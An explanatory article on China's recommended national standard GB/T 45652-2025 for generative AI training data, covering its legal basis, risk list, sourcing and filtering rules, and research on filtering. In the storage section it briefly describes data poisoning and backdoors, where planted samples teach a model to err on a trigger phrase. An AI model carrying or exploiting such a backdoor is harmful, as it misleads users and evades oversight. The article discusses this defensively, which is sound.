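# GB/T 45652-2025: China's security standard for generative AI training data

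## What the standard is and when it applies

GB/T 45652-2025 is a Chinese national standard for the data that companies use to train generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video. It covers the collection, cleaning, storage and use of that data, and describes how an assessor can check each step. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" stands for *tuijian* ("recommended"), so companies don't have to follow the standard unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it.

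The standard, *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), is fourteen pages long. Chapter 4 lists fifteen general requirements, such as backups and encryption. Chapters 5 and 6 cover pre-training data and fine-tuning data. Chapter 7, which takes up more than half of the pages, sets out the evaluation methods.

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards, proposed the standard and administers it. Twenty-eight organisations drafted it. Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing is listed first, followed by the national computer emergency response centre and the China Electronics Standardization Institute. Peking University and Tsinghua University also took part, as did the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, China's police ministry. Other drafters were companies that have to manage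 training data themselves, including Baidu, Huawei Cloud, Xiaomi, Ant Group, two Alibaba companies, and the model developers ModelBest and 01.AI.

### Safety, security and two kinds of training

The word 安全 (*anquan*) in the title means both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm). The drafters' own English title uses "security specification". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety" for the title of its translation of the 2024 draft, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), but used both words in the body. The standard contains both kinds of rule. Encryption protects a dataset from thieves, while removing racist text protects people who read the model's output. CSET also notes that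 安全 here includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or shows China in a poor light, which few English readers would expect from either word.

The drafters define pre-training as training on large-scale data that gives a model general knowledge. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses data from particular fields to prepare the model for service in them. For example, a developer might pre-train a model on a vast collection of web pages, then fine-tune it on a few thousand reviewed answers to medical questions. The Chinese term for the second stage, 优化训练, literally means "optimisation training" and is broader than the usual English sense of fine-tuning. It includes alignment, in which developers train a model to respect human values, and the drafters count prompts, labelled examples and distillation data (material taken from one model to train another) as data for this stage.

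### The binding rules behind it

The legal duties come from an older document, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued them with six other state bodies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces an English translation by China Law Translate. Five articles of the Measures concern training data.

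- **Article 2** limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public fall outside them.
- **Article 7** is the core. Providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and obtain consent for personal information unless another legal ground applies. They must also take effective measures to raise the quality of their data, which covers its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity, and comply with the data protection and cybersecurity laws.
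- **Article 17** requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization".
- **Article 19** obliges providers to cooperate with inspectors and, on request, to explain where their training data came from, what types it includes and how they labelled it.
- **Article 21** sends penalties mostly to other statutes, among them the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those are silent, authorities can warn, criticise publicly or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

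Article 7 requires sources to be lawful, but it does not specify which records would prove it, or how much objectionable material in a source is too much. TC260 began to fill that gap in February 2024 with technical document TC260-003, available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The document states that it supports the Interim Measures, and that providers going through filing should assess themselves by its chapter 9 and submit the report. A provider could do the assessment in-house or hire an outside agency. An in-house report needed the signatures of the organisation's legal representative and of the people responsible for the assessment as a whole and for its legal part.

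In April 2025 the ground that TC260-003 had covered passed into three national standards:

- GB/T 45654 covers a generative AI service as a whole: training data, the model itself, and measures such as complaint channels and protection for minors.
- GB/T 45652 covers pre-training and fine-tuning data in more depth.
- GB/T 45674 covers annotation, the labelling of examples for training.

GB/T 45654 descends directly from TC260-003, the February 2024 document, according to a note in the English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Xu Ke, Zhang Zhen, Hao Chunliang and Zhang Yanting are among the named drafters of both documents and of GB/T 45652, which may help to explain why so many provisions recur across the three.

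### How a recommended standard gains force

GB/T 45654 is more directly tied to the regulator's work than GB/T 45652. GB/T 45654 states in its introduction that it is aimed mainly at services able to shape public opinion or mobilise society, the same class that Article 17 of the Interim Measures singles out. It also states that it supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation, and that oversight departments can use it as a reference. It recommends using GB/T 45652 alongside it for pre-training and fine-tuning data.

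GB/T 45652 covers providers' handling of training data, their self-assessments, and assessments by third parties. The 2024 draft also included wording that it could serve as a reference for regulatory assessments. TC260 replaced this with the mention of third-party assessors in the final version and gave no reason in the text. Anyone claiming compliance with the final standard is also bound by the content of two others, GB/T 35273 on personal information and GB/T 41479 on network data processing. GB/T 45654 is listed only in the bibliography.

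Failing to meet GB/T 45652 is therefore not an offence in itself. Penalties under Article 21 are for breaches of the Interim Measures, and following the standard is one way to show that no breach occurred. If an inspector acting under Article 19 asks where a dataset came from, a provider that has kept the source records described in GB/T 45652 can answer. Much of the text also repeats the companion standard, GB/T 45654. For instance, both set a 5 percent ceiling on illegal and unhealthy information in data from a source, and both require filtering before training. A company that prepares its filing under GB/T 45654 has therefore already done much of the work for GB/T 45652. It still has to meet the more detailed rules, such as a minimum share of 1 percent for each source of a given type of data.

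Other documents can also require compliance with a standard. The Cyber Security Association of China's 2025 guideline on AI services for minors, *网络安全技术 向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引*, lists the national standard GB/T 45654 as a normative reference, meaning an indispensable part of the text. Anyone who adopts the guideline therefore also adopts that standard. A customer could similarly require compliance with GB/T 45652 in a purchase contract.

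None of this makes GB/T 45652 a mandatory standard, which would carry the prefix "GB" without the "T". That difference could soon matter more, because in July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China published a second draft revision of the general rules for internet services (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知*, 2026). Article 10 of the draft would require internet information services to meet the mandatory national standards for network products and services. The article would not cover GB/T 45652 unless the authorities reissued it as a mandatory standard.

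A university group that trains a model on web text and never opens it to the public is outside the Interim Measures and does not need to file, though it can still use the methods in GB/T 45652. A company that trains its own model and runs a chatbot for the general public will normally need to file. Its training data is then reviewed under GB/T 45654, with GB/T 45652 as the detailed guidance. A developer whose app only calls someone else's filed model through a programming interface registers with the local internet office instead of filing. If that developer has not trained a model, little of GB/T 45652 applies.

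The 2024 draft defined a generative AI service as any provision of content generation. The final definition takes its wording from GB/T 45654 and adds "to the public", which brings the standard into line with Article 2.

### "Shall" and "should"

The standard uses 应 ("shall") for requirements and 宜 ("should") for recommendations. A provider must meet the "shall" provisions to claim compliance, but the word does not make the voluntary standard law. For example, the standard requires providers to encrypt or otherwise protect data in transit, and recommends that they anonymise or de-identify personal information.

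In chapter 7, the drafters made the "should" provisions optional assessment items, so a provider can skip them and still pass. Under TC260-003, recommended provisions likewise had no effect on the overall conclusion. Some of the optional items are significant, including checking that fine-tuning data accords with human values and screening for data poisoning, where an attacker plants material in a training set to degrade a model or make it err on chosen inputs.

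### The 29 risks

Many of the standard's provisions depend on the meaning of "illegal and unhealthy information" (违法不良信息). According to a note in the standard, the term mainly refers to information containing any of the 29 risks listed in parts A.1 to A.4 of the appendix to GB/T 45654.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| A.1 Content contrary to "socialist core values" (8) | Inciting subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system; endangering national security or interests, or damaging the country's image; separatism, or harm to unity and stability; terrorism and extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity and pornography; false and harmful information; other legally prohibited content |
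| A.2 Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
| A.3 Commercial violations (5) | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; revealing trade secrets; using algorithms, data or platforms for monopoly or unfair competition; other violations |
| A.4 Violations of personal rights (7) | Harm to physical or mental health; use of a person's likeness without permission; damage to reputation; damage to honour; invasion of privacy; misuse of personal information; harm to other lawful rights |

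The groups closely follow Article 4 of the Interim Measures, which has one clause each on socialist values, discrimination, commercial conduct and individual rights. TC260 broke these clauses down into items that an assessor can count. A service that produces content on the list therefore violates binding rules, whatever the status of the standard.

The list is also broad. Each group ends with a catch-all, so the list is less precise than a count of 29 risks makes it seem. Political censorship is mainly in the first group, which includes "harming the national image" without stating a limit. On a strict reading, that might cover a foreign newspaper's report on a Chinese scandal. All 29 risks count equally, so a pirated novel and a call for insurrection are each one item of illegal and unhealthy information.

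The fifth part of the appendix adds two risks, grossly inaccurate content and unhelpful content, both in demanding settings such as medical or financial services. These bring the total to 31, but GB/T 45652 leaves them out of its definition, so wrong medical advice in a dataset would not count towards the 5 percent ceiling unless an assessor classed it as false and harmful information or as a danger to health. A separate general requirement to assess whether data is truthful partly covers such errors.

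The list's formal standing has weakened. It was a normative appendix in TC260-003, but it is an informative (资料性) one in GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), and GB/T 45652 refers to it only in a note. This probably changes little in practice, since GB/T 45652 has no other definition of the phrase.

### The position in late 2026

The Interim Measures remain in force after three years. The Cyberspace Administration of China cited them as the basis for filing in its notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, and 955 applications that call a filed model had completed the lighter registration. Four months earlier, the totals were 988 and 598, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Registrations are growing faster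 than filings, so a rising share of services relies on training data that another company collected. Applications already online must display the name and number of the filed or registered model they use.

It is unclear whether the authorities still accept an assessment based on TC260-003. GB/T 45654 covers the same topics, has been in effect since November 2025 and has a stated role in filing, so it is the safer choice for a provider preparing an application now.

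Newer rules exist alongside the Measures but do not replace them. Since 15 July 2026, separate interim measures have governed services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user; City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a Japanese translation. The July draft on internet services, which revises a different regulation, would add a section on "intelligent information services", according to the summary in Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). A general AI law was still in preparation that month, when Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reported that the state planning commission had called for it to be sped up.

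The larger change came in the Cybersecurity Law, one of the statutes that Article 21 refers to for penalties. The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20, quoted in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026), commits the state to support AI research, build up training data resources and computing power, and improve ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety oversight. This is a statement of policy that gives companies no new duty over their data. *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, likewise found that the amendments leave network operators' obligations unchanged and specify the penalties for breaching them. Those penalties are now heavier. Mondaq's *Data Newsletter* puts the maximum at 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million for an individual directly responsible, when a failure of cybersecurity duties has serious consequences.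 Missing a figure in GB/T 45652 is very unlikely to bring such a fine, but leaking a training set full of personal information might.

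## Choosing sources and documenting where data came from

Clause 5.1 of GB/T 45652 sets eight rules for collecting pre-training data. Clause 6.1 applies all eight to fine-tuning data and adds several more.

### The 5 percent test

A provider must assess data when collecting it and record the result. No more than 5 percent of the content may be illegal and unhealthy information, meaning content that shows any of the 29 risks. GB/T 45654 is more specific about the order of the checks. The provider first takes a random sample from a proposed source and does not collect from it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal and unhealthy information. After collection, the provider samples again. Under both standards, a source that exceeds 5 percent at this second check cannot be used for training. The second check is useful because a website may have changed, or because a crawler (a program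 that downloads pages automatically) may have reached parts of the site that the first sample missed.

The provider can check the sample by hand, with keywords or with a classification model. Neither standard sets a sample size, which matters for sources near the limit. If 6 percent of a site's pages are objectionable, a provider that samples 200 pages will find ten or fewer objectionable ones about a third of the time and wrongly accept the site. With 2,000 pages, the chance of that mistake falls to about 3 percent.

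The rule was stricter in the October 2023 draft of TC260-003, which CSET also translated. A source over 5 percent went on a blacklist, and the provider could not train on anything from it. TC260 replaced the blacklist with the two checks in February 2024. The 2024 draft of GB/T 45652 had no 5 percent rule for sources, so the drafters added it later.

### Refusals, licences and contracts

A provider that gathers its own data may not collect material that others have expressly prohibited it from collecting. GB/T 45654 gives two examples: web pages closed to crawlers by the Robots Exclusion Protocol or another technical barrier, and personal information whose subject has refused permission. Under the protocol, a site publishes a text file, robots.txt, listing the parts that automated visitors should not access. A crawler can ignore the file, but its provider then cannot claim compliance.

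This is an opt-out, so a site owner who does nothing has not refused. A ban on AI training in a site's terms of use probably counts as a refusal too, since clause 5.1 b does not limit the form a refusal can take. This is an interpretation, though, and the companion standard's examples for web pages are all technical. Because sites change their robots.txt files, a careful provider would save a dated copy with each crawl, although the standard does not require this.

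For open-source datasets, the provider must follow the licence or obtain a document authorising the use. If a licence allows only research, the provider needs further permission before training a commercial chatbot on the data. Some open datasets contain only web addresses, so the provider has to download the images or pages itself. GB/T 45654 treats this material as self-collected, so the provider must respect any site's refusal to allow collection as well as follow the dataset's licence.

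A buyer of data needs a legally valid contract or cooperation agreement, and must review the data itself as well as the seller's promises and supporting documents. Under GB/T 45654, the buyer may not use the data unless the seller can provide commitments about its source, quality and safety, backed by evidence. The required thoroughness of the review is not specified, so a buyer could read a few hundred items from a large dataset and record that as its review.

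### Personal information

The standard follows the Interim Measures in requiring consent or another legal ground for personal information. Sensitive personal information, such as medical records, requires either separate consent, meaning consent to that particular use and not to a general set of terms, or another legal ground. The October 2023 draft of TC260-003 went further for faces and other biometric data, calling for written consent unless another lawful condition applied.

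The alternative grounds matter most for web crawls, because no company can ask everyone named on millions of pages. The Personal Information Protection Law allows reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public, which may cover many of those pages. But the evaluation method in GB/T 45652 does not match the standard's own rule, because it lists only a record of the individual's authorisation as the expected result. A provider relying on another ground would be wise to record which one it used and why, and be ready to defend that choice to an assessor.

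Providers can more easily ask their own users about using their data. GB/T 45654 requires providers to tell users prominently when their input is used for training and to give them a convenient way to turn this off, such as an option no more than four clicks from the main screen.

### What records to keep

GB/T 45652 requires providers to document each outside source when they collect data from it, and later to attach metadata (data describing other data) to the individual samples.

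| Source | Record at collection | Metadata on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Address (URL) of the site | Address of the sample or of the page it came from |
| Outside organisation or individual | Dataset name and source organisation, plus the contract, licence or other authorisation | Dataset name, organisation name and similar details |
| Service user | The user's authorisation, the name of the service and an identifier for the user | Name of the service and an identifier for the user |

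Providers must keep any source information that comes with a sample. For data that providers collect themselves, the assessment method in GB/T 45654 also mentions timestamps, so it makes sense to record the time of each download.

A provider that added no metadata to its training data would fail the evaluation, although the standard's wording could suggest that metadata is optional. The 2024 draft required metadata on all samples, while the final text only describes what the metadata must contain "when adding" it. But under the evaluation method, the sampled data should carry this information, and the item is compulsory.

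User identifiers let a provider find and delete one person's contributions, but they also keep each sample linked to that person. The standard, however, recommends de-identifying personal information and storing the means of re-identification separately. A provider could probably satisfy both provisions by storing a coded identifier with each sample and separately storing the list that connects codes to accounts.

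Clause 4 d also requires the provider to keep training data securely separated by batch and to give the batches identifiers, so that their content is traceable. Suppose a newspaper complains that a chatbot repeats one of its articles. The provider can use the page address in the metadata to find the article in its dataset, and the batch identifier to see which batch it was in. If the provider also logged which batches each model was trained on, it can tell which models were trained on the article.

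The standard does not define "batch". In machine learning, the word often means the small group of examples a model processes in one training step. A large training run has so many of these that isolating each one would be impractical, so the drafters more likely meant a larger portion of data that a company prepares and loads together.

### Data made by other models

Developers often fine-tune a model on another model's output, for instance by training a smaller model to imitate thousands of answers written by a stronger one. For such data, clause 6.1 b of GB/T 45652 requires the provider of the AI service that generated it, the version, the time of acquisition and a data identifier. The 2024 draft listed the version, the time and "other relevant information".

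The version matters because one product name can cover several models over a year. If a developer learns that one release invented legal citations, it can remove the answers from that release and keep the rest. The records would also show whether a company had trained on a competitor's output, which the competitor's terms may forbid. Clause 6.1 b does not require the competitor's permission, but the general rule on outside sources, which covers contracts and licences, arguably does.

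Chapter 5 has no equivalent requirement for pre-training data, so a company that generates synthetic text for pre-training has no specific duty to record which model wrote it. Such a duty would be hard to meet for text from a web crawl, since pages written by AI often carry no label.

The developer must also check that fine-tuning data fits the purpose of the fine-tuning, and look for false knowledge and unsuitable expressions. A developer that fine-tunes in several rounds must record and publish the time and content of earlier versions, though the evaluation method covers only the recording. Data for a specialist field such as medicine must follow that field's rules, and the standard recommends choosing data certified by the industry or a recognised third party.

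### Several sources, each at least 1 percent

Each type of data must come from several sources, and each source must supply at least 1 percent of the data of that type. Code, images, audio and video are separate types, as is text in each language. TC260-003, GB/T 45654 and the 2024 draft of GB/T 45652 all call for multiple sources but set no minimum share. The final text doesn't explain the 1 percent minimum, which may be meant to stop a company from claiming diversity by adding a handful of documents to a single large source.

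Take a developer with 100 million Chinese text documents:

| Source | Documents | Share | Meets the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | 70 million | 70% | Yes |
| Licensed from a publisher | 20 million | 20% | Yes |
| Open dataset | 9.5 million | 9.5% | Yes |
| Service users | 0.5 million | 0.5% | No |

The user documents fail. To pass, the developer would need about 1.005 million of them, because each addition also enlarges the total. Deleting them would be much easier. The other three sources would then pass comfortably, so the developer would comply with the diversity rule even though its data had become less diverse.

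The result also depends on the unit of measurement, which the standard does not specify. If the user documents were on average three times as long as the others, they would make up about 1.5 percent of the text and would pass if their share were measured in characters.

The definition of a source is the larger problem. If every source must supply at least 1 percent of a type of data, that type can have at most 100 sources. GB/T 45654 counts a domain name as a data source, so each website in the example would have to contribute a million documents. No broad web crawl could meet that requirement, because most sites have far fewer pages.

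Two details in GB/T 45652 point to a more workable reading. First, it takes its list of 29 risks and its definition of a generative AI service from GB/T 45654 but does not include that standard in its normative references, so the domain-name definition does not automatically apply. Second, the rule refers to each source (每个数据来源), but the expected result in clause 7.2.1 b 5 refers to each kind of source (每种数据来源). If the kinds are websites, outside organisations or individuals, and service users, the whole crawl counts as one source and passes, but the user documents still fail, at 0.5 percent.

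That reading is an interpretation, and it causes a problem if a provider also applies it to the 5 percent test. If a crawl of 70 million pages counts as one source, a thoroughly objectionable site could go unnoticed among clean ones. The sensible approach is to apply the 5 percent test to each domain and the 1 percent floor to each broad kind of source, and to document that choice.

The expected result also appears to cover only open-source data. It begins with the words "in collecting open-source datasets" (收集开源数据集中), then requires at least two sources and a 1 percent share. Taken literally, this would limit the test to the 9.5 million open-source documents in the example. The rule and the preceding evaluation method both cover data of every language and format, which suggests that the narrower wording is a drafting slip, and a provider would be unwise to rely on it.

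### Foreign data and blocked information

Clause 5.1 h requires providers that collect data across borders to follow the relevant security laws and standards, without naming them. Under clause 5.3 b, each training batch that includes foreign data must also include a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data, but the clause gives no figure. "Foreign" (境外) means from outside mainland China, as CSET notes, so it includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

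The rule concerns where data comes from, not its language. A developer using English text from American websites could balance it with text published in China, whether in Chinese or English. It is less clear how to classify a foreign newspaper's article reposted on a Chinese site, or answers generated by a foreign AI model. Since an assessor will look for a record of reasonable mixing, a provider should at least set a ratio in advance and explain the choice.

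TC260 seems to have become less favorable to foreign data during drafting. The October 2023 draft of TC260-003 called for a reasonable mix of domestic and foreign sources, which CSET read as a requirement to include more foreign-language content. By February 2024 the rule applied only "if it is necessary to use foreign corpora". GB/T 45654 keeps the reference to necessity, but GB/T 45652 omits it, and its rule applies whenever a provider uses foreign data.

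The 2025 standards are more permissive than TC260-003 on one point. Both omit its ban on training on information blocked under China's cybersecurity laws, regulations and policy documents. The October 2023 draft of TC260-003 had linked the ban to Article 50 (as then numbered) of the Cybersecurity Law, which lets the authorities have illegal information from abroad blocked. The ban was already missing from the draft of GB/T 45654 published on 17 May 2024, less than three months after TC260-003 came out.

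TC260 gave no reason for the change in these texts. It could matter a lot in practice, because China blocks whole websites, including Wikipedia. On a strict reading of the old ban, a developer could not train on a Wikipedia article about mosses. Under the 2025 standards, the developer can judge the article by its content, subject to the 5 percent test, filtering and the rule on domestic data. The change does not make it lawful to get around the block to download the page, and a provider whose assessment still follows TC260-003 would still face the ban.

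### The draft opinions of November 2026

GB/T 45652 requires providers to keep their contracts but doesn't cover what to do if a contract doesn't mention AI training. The National Data Administration, the government body for data policy, addressed that gap on 26 November 2026 in draft opinions on data rules for AI. The agency had promised in June to implement rules on data rights as part of its first national plan for AI data, according to MLex's *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan* (2026). The draft is open for comment until 6 December, so the wording may change.

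The draft builds on China's division of data rights into rights to hold, use and commercially operate data. A company with the right to use data could train on it, and one with the right to operate data could supply it to others for training. Both would still have to respect the law, their contracts and other people's rights. Several points would matter to companies collecting training data:

- **Silent contracts.** If a contract does not specify what the data is for, the buyer could train on it or pass it to others for training. In the example above, this could settle doubts about the 20 million licensed documents if the publisher signed before anyone thought of AI training.
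- **Business and device data.** A company could train on data it lawfully collected in its own operations. It could also obtain a copy of data produced by its use of smart devices or cloud services. The service's operator would need the company's explicit authorisation to train on that data.
- **Contractors.** A firm that processes data for a client, such as a labelling company, would by default have no right to hold, use or sell it.
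- **Payment.** The agency encourages AI companies to pay for good data, including by exchanging data or models for it, and to offer creators free AI tools.

Buyers would also gain some protection from registration certificates, which record who holds rights in a dataset. The authorities would explore making a certificate an important factor when they decide whether a buyer took reasonable care and whether to reduce or waive its liability. If a problem with the data was found after training, the company could keep its rights in the model as long as it accepted its legal liability and broke no other law.

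The registration system began trial operation on 11 September 2026, with exchanges in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen as registrars, and published 56 certificates on its first day, People's Daily reported. Lin Yuchu, whose company supplies language data for a translation ring, told the newspaper that when a seller has no authoritative proof, buyers worry about whether the data came from a lawful source and who owns it.

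Developers that depend on web crawls would gain the least. The draft covers lawfully obtained data but does not explain when crawling is lawful, and it leaves copyright and personal information law in place. Registration does not yet solve the problem because, according to People's Daily, the registrars have common principles for public data collected by automated programs but not yet detailed criteria. The draft also supports keeping records of sources, authorisations and processing. A provider that already follows clause 5.1 d would have much of this evidence.

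## Filtering, protecting and using the data

A source can pass the 5 percent test and still contain objectionable material, which the provider must then remove. If 3 percent of a website's pages are objectionable, for example, the provider may collect the site but must remove those pages. This requirement is in clause 5.2 g of GB/T 45652, whose official English title is *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (SAMR and Standardization Administration of China [SAC], 2025). Before training, the provider must filter all data of every type and record how it handled what it found. It can use keywords, classification models (programs that sort content into categories), manual spot checks or other methods.

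A spot check covers only a sample, so in practice software has to filter the whole dataset, and people can check its output. An assessor will look for a record of the data's name, the filtering method, the result and what the provider did about it.

The 2024 draft was less strict about pre-training data. In CSET's translation, it required providers to identify and record risky content, but mentioned filtering only as an example of how to make a model less likely to produce such content. The final version keeps that example in clause 5.3 a and also makes filtering a separate requirement.

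Clause 5.2 g requires removing illegal and unhealthy information, so a provider can apparently cut one paragraph and keep the rest of the page. Some evidence supports doing so. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to stop models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Removing individual tokens (words or parts of words) suppressed medical ability as effectively as removing whole documents, and did less damage to other abilities.

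### What happened to the 10,000 keywords

The 2024 draft described the filtering tools in a normative appendix, which providers would have had to follow to claim compliance. It recommended a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. It set firm minimums for 17 of the 29 risks: 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the group on socialist values, and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These total 2,500, so providers could have chosen the other 7,500. The draft set no minimum for commercial violations or personal rights, which makes sense because a list of words cannot detect, for example, a pirated novel. For those risks it relied on classification models, which had to cover all 29 risks.

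TC260 dropped the appendix from the final text. Providers still need a keyword library for text, but the standard doesn't specify its size or how often to update it. The old figures are now in an appendix to GB/T 45654 that is informative, or "for Reference" in CSET's translation. A provider could therefore comply with GB/T 45652 using a list of 500 words, but this would be risky at filing because an assessor may well use the methods in GB/T 45654.

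Weekly updates to the word list suit a live chatbot better than a training set. A word added in May doesn't affect a model trained in March unless the provider also uses the list to screen users' questions or the model's answers.

Filtering by keywords alone also removes a lot of harmless text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) flagged documents as related to biological threats if they contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. In one test set, this caught 98 percent of the relevant documents, but 56 percent of the flagged documents were irrelevant. For some of the models in the study, a classification model then reviewed each flagged document to decide whether to remove it. Building and running both stages took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, so filtering a whole text dataset is practical. However, a Chinese provider has to cover many more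 subjects, and has to filter images and video as well.

### Images, sound and other languages

Clause 5.2 i requires different tools for each type of data:

- **Text** needs a keyword library, a library of ambiguous terms, and a classification model that recognises private and sensitive information. The ambiguity library could help a filter to tell shooting a film from shooting a person.
- **Images** need recognition or classification models, or a similar mechanism, to remove illegal and unhealthy information and material that raises intellectual property problems.
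- **Audio** needs equivalent tools for sound.
- **Video** needs the image and audio checks together with methods for the video itself, perhaps because a harmless picture and a harmless soundtrack can be objectionable in combination.

Providers must also assess each language separately and build keyword libraries, classification models or similar tools for it. The standard makes no exception for languages with little text in the data. A large web crawl can contain more than a hundred languages, and few companies have staff who can compile a list of sensitive terms in, say, Icelandic. Since each language also needs several sources, the easiest way to comply may be to discard text in the less common languages.

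A provider that translates training data must check that the translation is as safe as the original. For instance, a translator might render a neutral word as a slur, or a slur as a neutral word that the filter misses. The standard also recommends adapting filters to each language's grammar and context.

### Intellectual property

Clause 5.2 h requires providers to have an intellectual property policy and put someone in charge of it. They must identify the main risks of infringement, and may not train on data they find to be infringing. For literary, artistic and scientific works, they should focus on copyright, both in the training data and in what the model generates. They must also provide a channel for complaints, and update the policy in response to complaints and changes in national policy. In the user agreement, they must warn users about the intellectual property risks of generated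 content and set out who is responsible for what.

The standard does not settle whether training on a lawfully obtained but unlicensed book infringes copyright, so a provider that believes such training is lawful could keep the book. The ban also depends on what the provider finds, which gives providers a reason not to look too closely, although the duty to identify the main risks partly limits this.

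TC260-003 (2024), in CSET's translation, recommended that providers publish a summary of the protected material in their training data and let outsiders ask, through the complaints channel, how they had used particular data. Neither recommendation appears in GB/T 45652 or in the intellectual property clause of GB/T 45654, both from 2025. Rights holders can still complain, but they may not learn that a company used their work until a chatbot repeats part of it.

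### Storage, deletion and poisoned data

Under clause 4, a provider must have a security policy that classifies data by type and sensitivity, assigns responsibility for protecting it, and says how to respond to incidents. It must back up stored data and protect data in transit, for example with encryption. Under the evaluation method, it should also have access controls and check users' identity. The provider must regularly assess data security, and train and test staff in key positions. The standard recommends that the systems meet level 3 of China's five-level scheme for grading the security of computer systems.

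A provider must also have a deletion procedure that specifies what it will delete and requires approval and a log. When a person asks a provider to delete their information, the provider must do so within a set time. The standard recommends making deleted data unrecoverable, for instance by overwriting it repeatedly or destroying the disk. The deletion clause does not mention backups, so a careful provider would include them in its procedure.

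A bigger gap is that when a provider deletes personal data from the dataset, the standard doesn't require it to retrain the model or remove the data from it. The model may still be able to output a deleted phone number, for example. Removing personal details before training is therefore much more effective than deleting them afterwards, yet the standard only recommends de-identification.

The evaluation method gives pseudonyms and k-anonymity as examples of de-identification. To achieve k-anonymity, a provider alters a table until each person's identifying details match those of at least k − 1 other people. If k is 5, for example, any combination of age and postcode in the table will match at least five people. This works for customer records arranged in columns, but is hard to apply to a web page about someone's life.

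Checking for data poisoning is optional too. An attacker might flood a dataset with mislabelled or irrelevant data, or add samples with a particular feature that later triggers an error. A spam filter, for example, might learn to accept any message containing a certain phrase. Clause 4 n recommends that providers look for such data and repair or remove it. The 2024 draft named poisoning as a main risk to training data but had no specific rule against it. GB/T 45654 does require providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that poisoning can create, like the phrase in the spam example.

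### Extra checks for fine-tuning

All the filtering rules apply to fine-tuning data, and clause 6 adds more. A provider in a specialist field such as medicine needs a way to find and deal with false, misleading, invented or altered content. After filtering, fine-tuning data must not contain any known safety risks. Any personal information left in it needs the person's authorisation, and the standard mentions no other legal ground here. The provider must also promptly delete temporary files produced by filtering, because they might otherwise build up into a collection of the worst material.

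Besides records of which model produced AI-generated data, clause 6.3 b requires providers that use such data for fine-tuning to have a mechanism for assessing the risk of hallucination, where a model makes something up. If a model invents a drug dose and a developer trains another model on the answer, the second model may learn the dose as fact. The standard does not explain how to do the assessment. Assessors look for the mechanism in the provider's policies and for records of its findings. A provider that generates text for pre-training has only the general duty to assess whether data is truthful.

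The standard also recommends checking prompts, labelled examples and distillation data against "human values or ethics" (人类价值观或伦理道德). It does not define the phrase or explain how human values relate to the "socialist core values" in the list of risks, so providers can largely decide for themselves what human values are. Although the check is optional, clause 6.3 c *requires* providers to use data that accords with human values or ethics when aligning a model. To pass, a provider needs to include this requirement in its policies and have a record explaining how it chose its alignment data.

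### Can filtering remove dangerous knowledge?

The standard assumes that filtering makes a model safer. O'Brien and colleagues tested this for biology by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained one model on the full dataset of 550 billion tokens. For the others, they removed documents related to biological threats and replaced them with permitted text. They then tested the models on subjects such as dual-use virology (virus research with both peaceful and harmful uses).

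| Filtering | Threat-related questions, multiple choice | Threat-related questions, each answer rated separately | General knowledge, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, then a classification model | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

On the harder version of the test, where the models could not compare the possible answers, filtering reduced their scores on threat-related questions to about 25 percent, the same as random guessing. It barely affected their general knowledge. Even when trained on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, the filtered models resisted learning it far better than models with safeguards added after training. However, they could answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so a chatbot with a search tool could still look up and use the missing information.

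These models were small by current standards, and multiple-choice questions are a crude measure of danger. But filtering may work even better on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that, with filtering, their largest models needed 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the same amount of medicine.

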